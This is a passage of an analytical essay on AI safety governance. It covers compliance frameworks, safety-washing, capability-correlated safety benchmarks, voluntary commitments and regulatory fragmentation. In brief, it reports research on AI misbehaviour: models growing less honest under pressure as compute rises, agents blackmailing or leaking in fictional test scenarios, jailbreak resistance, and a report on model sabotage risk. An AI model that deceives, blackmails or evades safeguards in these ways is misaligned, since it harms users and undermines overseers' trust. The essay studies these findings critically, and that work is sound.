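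|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework** | Written for legal compliance | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy** | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework** | Written for legal compliance | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
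| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework** | Voluntary | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |

A suspicious reader could see Edelman's process here. On this reading, the company writes one document for the authorities and keeps the one that guides its decisions where they can't enforce it. Anthropic's transparency page gives this some support, since it calls the voluntary policy the company's "internal guidebook" and the other document its "compliance framework". The Attorney General can sue over a departure from the framework that SB 53 requires, but a company that misses a goal in a voluntary policy has not necessarily broken any law. The separation doesn't fully protect the company, however, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

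A more charitable explanation is that a separate voluntary document lets a company set more ambitious goals. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. If every published promise can lead to a fine, lawyers will advise a company to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Anthropic's policy now includes a public list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", as well as reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it.

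Anthropic's voluntary policy is still more demanding than its legal compliance framework in some respects, but the framework is now broader on some risks. When Anthropic published the framework, the policy in force was its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version also removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. The compliance framework still covers all of these.

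Fear of fines does not explain the lost commitment well, because the commitment was already in the voluntary document. Anthropic said instead that pausing alone could let less careful competitors set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. They noted that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar protections.

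A company can close a gap between its policy and its practice by improving the practice or by lowering the policy's requirements. Either change makes the documents more accurate, but only better practice reduces the risk. Anthropic changed its promise about future protections, and Williams and Freund stress that it did not weaken any existing ones.

Anthropic's current policy is fairly clearly weaker on the decision test than its 2025 policy, under which a finding that safeguards were inadequate was supposed to stop a release. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors in developing highly capable models. Otherwise it can proceed and explain why in a risk report, with approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument rests heavily on what competitors are doing. It can still choose to pause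 at any time. An annual outside review will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The old policy also shows a drawback of tying findings firmly to decisions. A finding that can stop a release is less useful when the people who make it stand to lose by it. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. The new policy, released two weeks later, replaced that threshold with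 a higher one.

As written, OpenAI's compliance document is stricter than Anthropic's current voluntary policy. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model while its remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment". To prove a violation of this commitment, a prosecutor would probably have to show that OpenAI had judged a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

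The section on harmful manipulation, such as election interference, comes closest to checkbox compliance. The EU's Code of Practice covers this risk, but it is not one of the categories that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks. OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks, with examples of what a model at each level could do. It sets no levels for manipulation, describes its approach as exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be right, and it is useful for regulators to know. But without such levels, the document identifies no test result on manipulation that would lead OpenAI to hold back a model.

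## Safety-washing and voluntary commitments

Safety-washing means presenting work or commitments as safety progress when they do little for safety. Unlike checkbox compliance, which responds to a rule, it is meant to impress an audience such as customers, investors, recruits or legislators. OpenAI wrote its thin section on manipulation to satisfy regulators. If the company advertised that section as proof that its models could not sway an election, it would be safety-washing.

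Checkbox compliance and safety-washing can occur separately. A developer that sends California a hollow, confidential summary of its internal risks is engaging in checkbox compliance but not safety-washing, because hardly anyone will see the summary. A company that announces its "safest model yet" because of a higher score on a question-and-answer test may be safety-washing even in a country with no AI law. A company does both when it publishes an empty framework because the law requires one and then cites it in its advertising.

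### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", the practice of misleadingly presenting a company or product as good for the environment. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that these figures came from a book hostile to the company. Critics of technology companies had already adapted "greenwashing" to "ethics washing" in the late 2010s, to describe companies that published AI principles or set up ethics boards mainly to look responsible. A commenter on Scholl's post remembered hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl probably spread the word rather than coined it.

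Greenwashing can do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Similarly, a company's safety work can be useful and still be safety-washing if the company greatly overstates what the work achieves.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term in a narrower, testable sense, to mean passing off improvements in a model's general ability as improvements in its safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mostly measured general ability.

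They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put every test on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They combined each model's 12 results into one weighted sum, its capability score. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that makes the models' scores differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

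Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman correlation. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

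| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Answers questions about long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| **ETHICS** | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
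| **Human-written jailbreaks** | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| **Sycophancy** | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| **WMDP (biology)** | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. On some of the others, more capable models did worse. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score as safety progress, and say nothing about the model's greater knowledge of pathogens.

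The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as it expects to be. A model that is 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure, adds a second term to the calibration error. In this example, that term is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, so the first model gets a penalty of 0.21 and the second about 0.05, although neither is better calibrated. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

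Ren and colleagues attributed some safety-washing to public relations and some to less calculated habits. People tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety work when they apply for grants.

The benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation, since more capable models probably repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits their users. But a developer cannot credit its safety work for the improvement without comparing the model with others of similar ability. The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, pointed out that the more capable models may also be newer and have had more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations did not show causation, but defended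 them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models improve.

adamk and colleagues also said that they had not focused on "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a certain level of ability. The pathogen tests in safety frameworks are mostly of this kind, and a high correlation with capability is no objection to a test that is supposed to detect a capability.

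The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now well behind the best, so the exact figures are out of date. Ren and other researchers have since built a test that separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they reported that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents plan long computer tasks safely, found that models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely.

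In the most direct follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about twice as many models, the jailbreak correlation moved to 0.34 and the blackmail and leaks correlation to −0.16, though both changes could be due to chance. Capability was therefore an unreliable guide to safety, although it predicted task success fairly well.

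The benchmarks also disagreed with one another. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Incompetence may have helped it, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe and the model was one of the weakest on a science exam. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work, Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

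*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) also found contradictory rankings. A company that can choose among several benchmarks can therefore often find one on which its model scores well. Even benchmarks chosen honestly may miss the important dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had already defined.

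### The 2023 White House commitments

Companies also make promises about their own conduct, which outsiders can try to check. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

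The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the 16 scored zero. (The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results, apparently because of conflicting scores for Palantir.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well without saying how, since a detailed description could help a thief. High scores can also mislead. The best average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies received the points even though they made no models that produce either.

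The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but each had commercial reasons to do so even without a promise to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require companies to say what they did differently as a result.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the first 16 signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, set limits on acceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. Meeting every part is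 a demanding standard, because a company could publish a framework on time and still fall short.

The nonprofit SaferAI produced the fullest assessment of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. In many frameworks, the company wrote that it "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

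Relying on documents is less of a problem here because the researchers set out to grade the documents themselves. A low score is good evidence that a company has promised little in writing, but weak evidence about its conduct, which may be more or less careful than its framework. The percentages also depend on the standard. Nuclear operators developed their controls over decades, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI safety. But they also calculated that a company matching the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

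### The AI Safety Index

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which go beyond written promises to include test results, safety research, whistleblower policies and military work. Seven outside experts gave the grades, although not every expert graded every area. The evidence, up to June 3, came mostly from public documents, news reports and benchmark results, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

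Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the results table, the highest grade any of the nine received for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities was a D+.

The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are true. It also has difficulty telling poor safety practices from poor disclosure. None of the three failing companies answered the survey, so their grades partly reflect the lack of a response. Some indicators also reward companies for agreeing with the institute's own policy positions. One such indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

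Small changes between editions mean little, because the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. This finding depends much less on judgment or inside information than the others, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

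### Whether promises hold off regulation

Critics fear that voluntary commitments make laws seem unnecessary. Once a company makes a promise, they argue, the public relaxes and legislators turn to something else. The company may then weaken the promise when keeping it becomes expensive, with no law there to replace it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the July index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

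The voluntary commitments were not presented as a permanent substitute for law. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor. In December 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that American AI companies were still "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding standards, according to The American Bazaar. The lobbying supports the critics' case more than the commitments do, because a company can make voluntary commitments without opposing regulation.

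Congress has not passed a law like SB 53 since 2023, but three states have. It is impossible to know what legislators would have done without the voluntary commitments. The evidence better supports a more modest criticism, that the commitments may have helped shape the state laws even though they did not prevent them. The laws share the main elements of the Seoul commitments.

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that a published promise gives outsiders something to enforce, as California now does by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that when a company writes down how much risk it will accept, any later weakening is visible, and that one company's specific commitment undercuts its competitors' claims that such a commitment is impractical. The retreat from pause pledges partly supports this view. Critics could document the retreat because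 the companies had published the pledges, but publication did not prevent it. Outsiders also cannot enforce a loose promise, such as one that a company "may consider" a pause.

### What could refute the charge

Accusations of safety-washing can also be empty, because an accusation that fits anything a company might do gives no information about that company. A critic can dismiss a published safety framework as public relations, but call the company reckless if it doesn't publish one. The critic can also say that any promise the company keeps must have been easy to keep, and that any promise it drops was never sincere.

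Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a 2023 forum post, observed that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Accusers therefore have to specify which claim they dispute and what would prove the accusation wrong. If a company advertises a benchmark result, it could answer the charge by showing that its model beats others of similar capability. If it promises to protect its model weights, checking who can copy them would provide much better evidence than searching its website.

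A company's willingness to bear a cost for a commitment is also evidence that the commitment is sincere. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have interpreted its limits more loosely and kept the contract.

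That does not settle whether Anthropic can keep to those limits in its other military work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in an airstrike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. It is hard to see how the company could have confirmed this without knowing what its model had done.

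## The argument that fragmentation causes checkbox compliance

AI companies wrote vague safety frameworks before any law required them, so fragmented laws cannot be the only cause of empty compliance. They could still make it more common. The argument that they do has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each new legal regime adds documentation work.
2. Only a limited number of people can do safety work, and the same people have to supply what goes into the documents.
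3. Authorities can see a company's documents more easily than its practice.
4. Companies put their effort where authorities can see it.
5. Therefore, more regimes mean more paper and less safety work.

The argument combines two mechanisms, and legislators could address either one without addressing the other. The first is a shortage of time, which would affect even a company that cared only about safety, because its experts can't test the model while they are preparing filings for three states. The second is an incentive. A company that mainly wants to avoid fines will favor work that produces a document, even if its experts have time to spare.

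### How much work another regime adds

Companies do complain about the number of rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that are unsure which frameworks and standards to follow, or which outside firms to hire to check their compliance. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026), a review of 45 articles, lists fragmented rules and heavy burdens on smaller firms among three linked obstacles to using AI responsibly in fields such as healthcare and energy.

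Neither work measures how many hours it takes to comply with an extra regime, and both cover far more than frontier safety. The burden on smaller firms is also less relevant here, because the heaviest state duties fall only on large developers. The Völkerrechtsblog post, which strongly criticizes fragmentation, concedes that large organizations can easily afford separate compliance teams for different jurisdictions.

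The best objection to the first premise is that much of the work different jurisdictions require is the same. A developer that has tested its model for California does not have to test it again before reporting to New York. How much this helps depends on how much of the work carries over, as a simple calculation with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a developer's safety staff have 10,000 working hours a year, and complying with a first regime takes 1,500 of them. The developer faces five regimes in all. For each of the other four, it can reuse a share *r* of the original work and has to do the rest from scratch. The total is:

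1,500 × (1 + 4(1 − *r*)) hours

If 80% of the work is reusable, each additional regime costs 300 hours and the total is 2,700. If only 20% is reusable, each additional regime costs 1,200 hours and the total is 6,300. The developer has 7,300 hours left for other safety work in the first case and 3,700 in the second, although it faces five regimes in both. The same formula gives totals for other numbers of regimes:

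| Share of work reusable | Two regimes | Five regimes | Ten regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 1,800 hours | 2,700 hours | 4,200 hours |
| **50%** | 2,250 hours | 4,500 hours | 8,250 hours |
| **20%** | 2,700 hours | 6,300 hours | 12,300 hours |

Complying with two regimes that have little in common costs as much as complying with five similar ones. Ten similar regimes cost less than five that share half their content. At least across this range, the similarity of the rules therefore matters more than their number, so the number of AI laws is a poor measure of the burden on a developer.

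Some real regimes overlap more than others. Suppose a developer complies with California's law first, and 90% of that work carries over to New York and Illinois but only 50% to the European Union. New York and Illinois then add 150 hours each and the EU adds 750, which brings the total to 2,550 hours. These percentages are also guesses, but they fit what CSIS found about how closely the state laws match and where the EU's rules differ. With these numbers, merging the three state laws into one would save at most 300 hours.

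Reuse still takes work, because someone has to check that a text written for one law satisfies another. Two laws can use nearly the same words but count their deadlines from different moments. Changes to the rules also undo earlier work, as they did in Colorado. Economists have measured the costs of overlapping regulators in finance and other established industries, but no one appears to have published comparable figures for frontier developers.

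### Whether safety staff are a fixed supply

The calculation assumes that the developer has 10,000 hours whatever the law requires. The review of responsible AI work by Deng and colleagues found evidence that such hours are scarce. More than 120 of its 161 studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described severely understaffed teams and managers who spent their hiring budgets on products. They often had to fit their evaluations into the product team's schedule, which left time only for a superficial check.

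Some of these practitioners feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, and several studies found that documentation had become just a compliance task. This suggests how a lack of time could widen the means-ends gap. Staff still run the test the framework promises, but they run a quick version that is less likely to find problems.

The practitioners mostly blamed the shortage on commercial pressure, though, rather than on the number of regulators. The review supports the claim that overstretched teams produce empty paperwork much more strongly than the claim that fragmented laws overstretch them.

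The law may even relieve the shortage. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite legal risk when they ask for staff and money, and that the tactic works particularly well in companies with established legal departments. Some companies created roles and internal policies because they expected a law, before anyone could enforce it. In the invented example, suppose the five similar regimes led the developer to add 3,000 hours of staff time. After 2,700 hours of compliance work, it would have 10,300 hours left, slightly more than it had before any of the laws. With the same addition under the five dissimilar regimes, it would have only 6,700.

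A bigger budget does not immediately give a company more experts, and many people doing responsible AI work lack the training for it. A company may also respond to a new law by hiring lawyers and technical writers, who can do some of the drafting but cannot judge whether a pathogen test predicts real danger. The number of new staff is therefore less informative than what they do and whether anyone can stop a release on their advice.

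All of this evidence is seriously limited as a guide to frontier AI, because most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. Those companies can pay for more staff than most, but they also release models quickly, so their safety teams may be just as short of time.

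### What several authorities can see

The premise that authorities see documents more easily than practice is hard to dispute, because no state law sends an official to check a model. But a critic can reply that several authorities may catch what one would miss.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of four authorities has a 20% chance of noticing that a developer has departed from its framework. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If all four rely only on the same document, the probability could stay close to 20%, because a false statement that convinces one reader will probably convince the others.

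Reuse therefore saves staff time but also reduces the benefit of having several regulators. Four authorities help most when they can get information in different ways. The European Commission can demand access to a model, Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028, and a California employee can report a violation. These methods may reveal more than four differently worded questionnaires, and they probably take less of the safety team's time.

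Having several authorities also protects against the failure of one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who modeled AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and prevented it from enforcing EU privacy law. A company that has captured one authority can still face enforcement by an independent one elsewhere.

### Measured and unmeasured work

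Economics has a standard explanation for the incentive mechanism. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with limited energy may respond to the bonus by drilling pupils for the test and neglecting everything else.

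In the model, the teacher chooses how much effort to put into the measured task and the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that she does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, because people enjoy their work up to a point. The employer then chooses the bonus. Rewarding the measured task is worthwhile only if this quantity is positive:

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. *C*₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. *C*₁₂ is how much more burdensome unmeasured work becomes when she does more measured work. *C*₁₂ divided by *C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work she drops for each extra unit of measured work.

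Roughly the same reasoning applies to a regulator and a developer. Documents are the measured task, careful safety work is the unmeasured one, and the threat of a fine replaces the bonus. Suppose an extra hour on documents is worth 1 to the public and an extra hour of safety work is worth 3. If each extra hour on documents displaces half an hour of safety work, its net value is 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, so pressing the developer for better documents does more harm than good.

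But the sign of *C*₁₂ reverses if writing a document makes safety work easier, because the two tasks are then complements. An engineer explaining a test in writing may notice that it omits an obvious method of attack, and fix it. If each extra hour on documents leads to half an hour more of safety work, the result is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, and the regulator should press harder.

Deng and colleagues report evidence for both possibilities. In one field study, poor records of how a team had chosen its data features and metrics left people unable to interpret the evaluation results, so better documents would have helped. But in finance, human resources and healthcare, which already had privacy and discrimination laws, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it. More recently, some companies have begun judging employees partly on the quality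 of their documentation. That should improve the documents, but under the model it could also draw effort away from work the company does not judge.

This incentive does not require fragmentation. A single state's reporting law is enough to make a developer favor paperwork, just as a single test is enough to make a teacher neglect creative thinking. Replacing five regimes with one would leave the incentive in place if the new regime also judged companies by their documents.

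Fragmentation can strengthen the incentive. If three states can each fine a developer for departing from the same framework, a mistake could cost three times as much. This may encourage the developer to follow its framework more carefully, but also to write one that nobody could prove it had broken.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to limit the diversion of effort. One is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, as a developer does when it sets up a compliance team so that its researchers can keep testing. But the compliance team can become the kind of buffer that Michael Power saw in audits. If it writes the compliance documents alone, the researchers will not learn anything from writing them.

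The other way is to measure more of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that homeowners rarely include penalties for late completion in remodeling contracts, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder facing such a penalty might rush and do careless work that the homeowner could not detect. Holmstrom and Milgrom say commercial contracts do include these penalties because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. By the same reasoning, heavy fines for late or incomplete safety reports are less risky when the regulator can also check the tests behind the reports.

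*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI law. It argues that when duties increase with a system's assessed risk, companies have reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of the actual harm, and that doing so is rational rather than a sign of bad character. The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that companies care little about safety for its own sake. But a developer that expects a serious accident to ruin its business has a reason to do unmeasured safety work even if regulators can't see it.

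### When companies follow the strictest rule

A company subject to five sets of rules can meet the strictest set everywhere instead of handling each one separately. Differences between jurisdictions may then raise standards.

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose strict car emission standards influenced the rest of the country. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes it as the opposite of the Delaware effect, in which American states loosened their corporate laws to compete for company registrations. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market has to redesign its product. It may then sell the same product at home to save money, and lobby for the same rule there so that its domestic competitors have to meet it too.

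Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended this idea to the EU. She distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules elsewhere by choice, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions for the de facto effect:

- The jurisdiction has a large market.
- It has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
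- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply maintain different versions for different markets.

The first condition explains why an EU directive on recycling cars influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in the EU. Bradford also noted that different jurisdictions may be stricter on different points. A company that cannot separate its markets may then have to meet the stricter rule on each point, in which case fragmentation produces a higher standard than any one jurisdiction's law would alone.

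The evidence for the effect is mixed even for environmental rules. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what industries in American states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. California's influence on car standards may therefore not extend to other regulation.

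Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would spread in both ways. Their reasoning is based largely on the cost of making two versions of a product. If a rule affects a basic feature, the developer may have to split the product early and maintain both versions from then on. This seems to apply to general-purpose models, since training a second model for Europe would be very expensive.

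Some duties, however, are easier than others to meet separately in each jurisdiction. A developer that removes dangerous biological data before training a model does so for every customer, but it can report an incident quickly to New York and take longer to tell California. Strict rules should therefore spread more readily when they affect how a developer builds its model than when they affect what it files. Siegmann and Anderljung expected record-keeping and risk management rules to spread as well, so a company might also apply the EU's paperwork worldwide, which would reduce duplication without making the paperwork more useful.

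Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They also point out that a company can withdraw from a market instead of complying. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided releasing some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. When a company does this, people elsewhere use the model without the protections the European rules would have added.

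### Regulatory arbitrage

Fragmentation can also cause harm without creating any paperwork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. A developer that moved its riskiest work to a country with weak laws could follow those laws sincerely and in full. This would not be checkbox compliance, and simplifying the paperwork would not bring the work back.

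Arbitrage depends on differences in strictness, so a developer has little to gain from it when choosing between California, New York and Illinois. It is also difficult when a law applies based on where a developer sells rather than where its office is. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act can cover providers in other countries if people in the EU are meant to use their systems' output. A developer that moves its headquarters may therefore still be covered if it keeps its European customers. Work that never reaches those customers, such as research using a model that the company keeps for itself, is easier to move.

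Companies can also exploit borders within their own operations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of a company that places a human decision-maker between an AI system abroad and a user in Europe so it can argue that the output came from a person. Faveri and colleagues list preventing such venue shopping among the reasons for deliberately making national rules overlap.

Some developers use the threat of regulatory arbitrage to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned that arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It responds that China, often cited as the lightly regulated competitor, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. This weakens the claim that developers could escape regulation by moving there, though they might still be able to do so elsewhere.

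Evidence from environmental law also suggests that companies move less often than they threaten to. Vogel and Kagan reviewed studies of American states and of countries and found that strict environmental rules had little effect on where firms located, partly because most firms' compliance costs were modest. Frontier developers may have even less reason to leave if their compliance costs are small compared with what they spend on computing.

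But Vogel and Kagan acknowledged that the fear of losing business can hold governments back even when the fear is unfounded. A developer that threatens to leave California may persuade legislators to drop a requirement without moving. Researchers who count relocations would miss this effect, because the developer would still be in California and would comply fully with the weaker law.

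## Evidence from privacy law and hiring audits

Older laws allow a partial test of the argument that more regulatory regimes lead to more paperwork and less safety work. Privacy laws have required companies to assess and document their own risks for years, and New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since 2023. These laws don't address catastrophic risks, but like the frontier AI laws, they rely on companies to describe their own systems honestly.

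### How privacy duties became forms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data. It also requires companies to keep records of how they use the data, write an impact assessment before any use that poses a high risk to the people concerned, and in many cases appoint a data protection officer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sues companies over unfair or misleading privacy practices. It settles most cases, and some settlements require the company to run a privacy program and have an outsider assess it about every two years.

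In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) used Edelman's account of symbolic compliance to study how companies responded to these duties. He spent 20 months interviewing privacy officers, lawyers and engineers. He also interviewed privacy software vendors and watched them demonstrate their products. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, during which he observed design work inside companies.

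In Solove's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman described two companies that had reduced the impact assessment to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. At one, engineers were told to "just check 'no'" in every box, meaning that their work posed no privacy risk. The lawyers and privacy staff who wrote the chart told him they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy. A form whose answers are set in advance fails the decision test because it can never contain a finding that would change a product.

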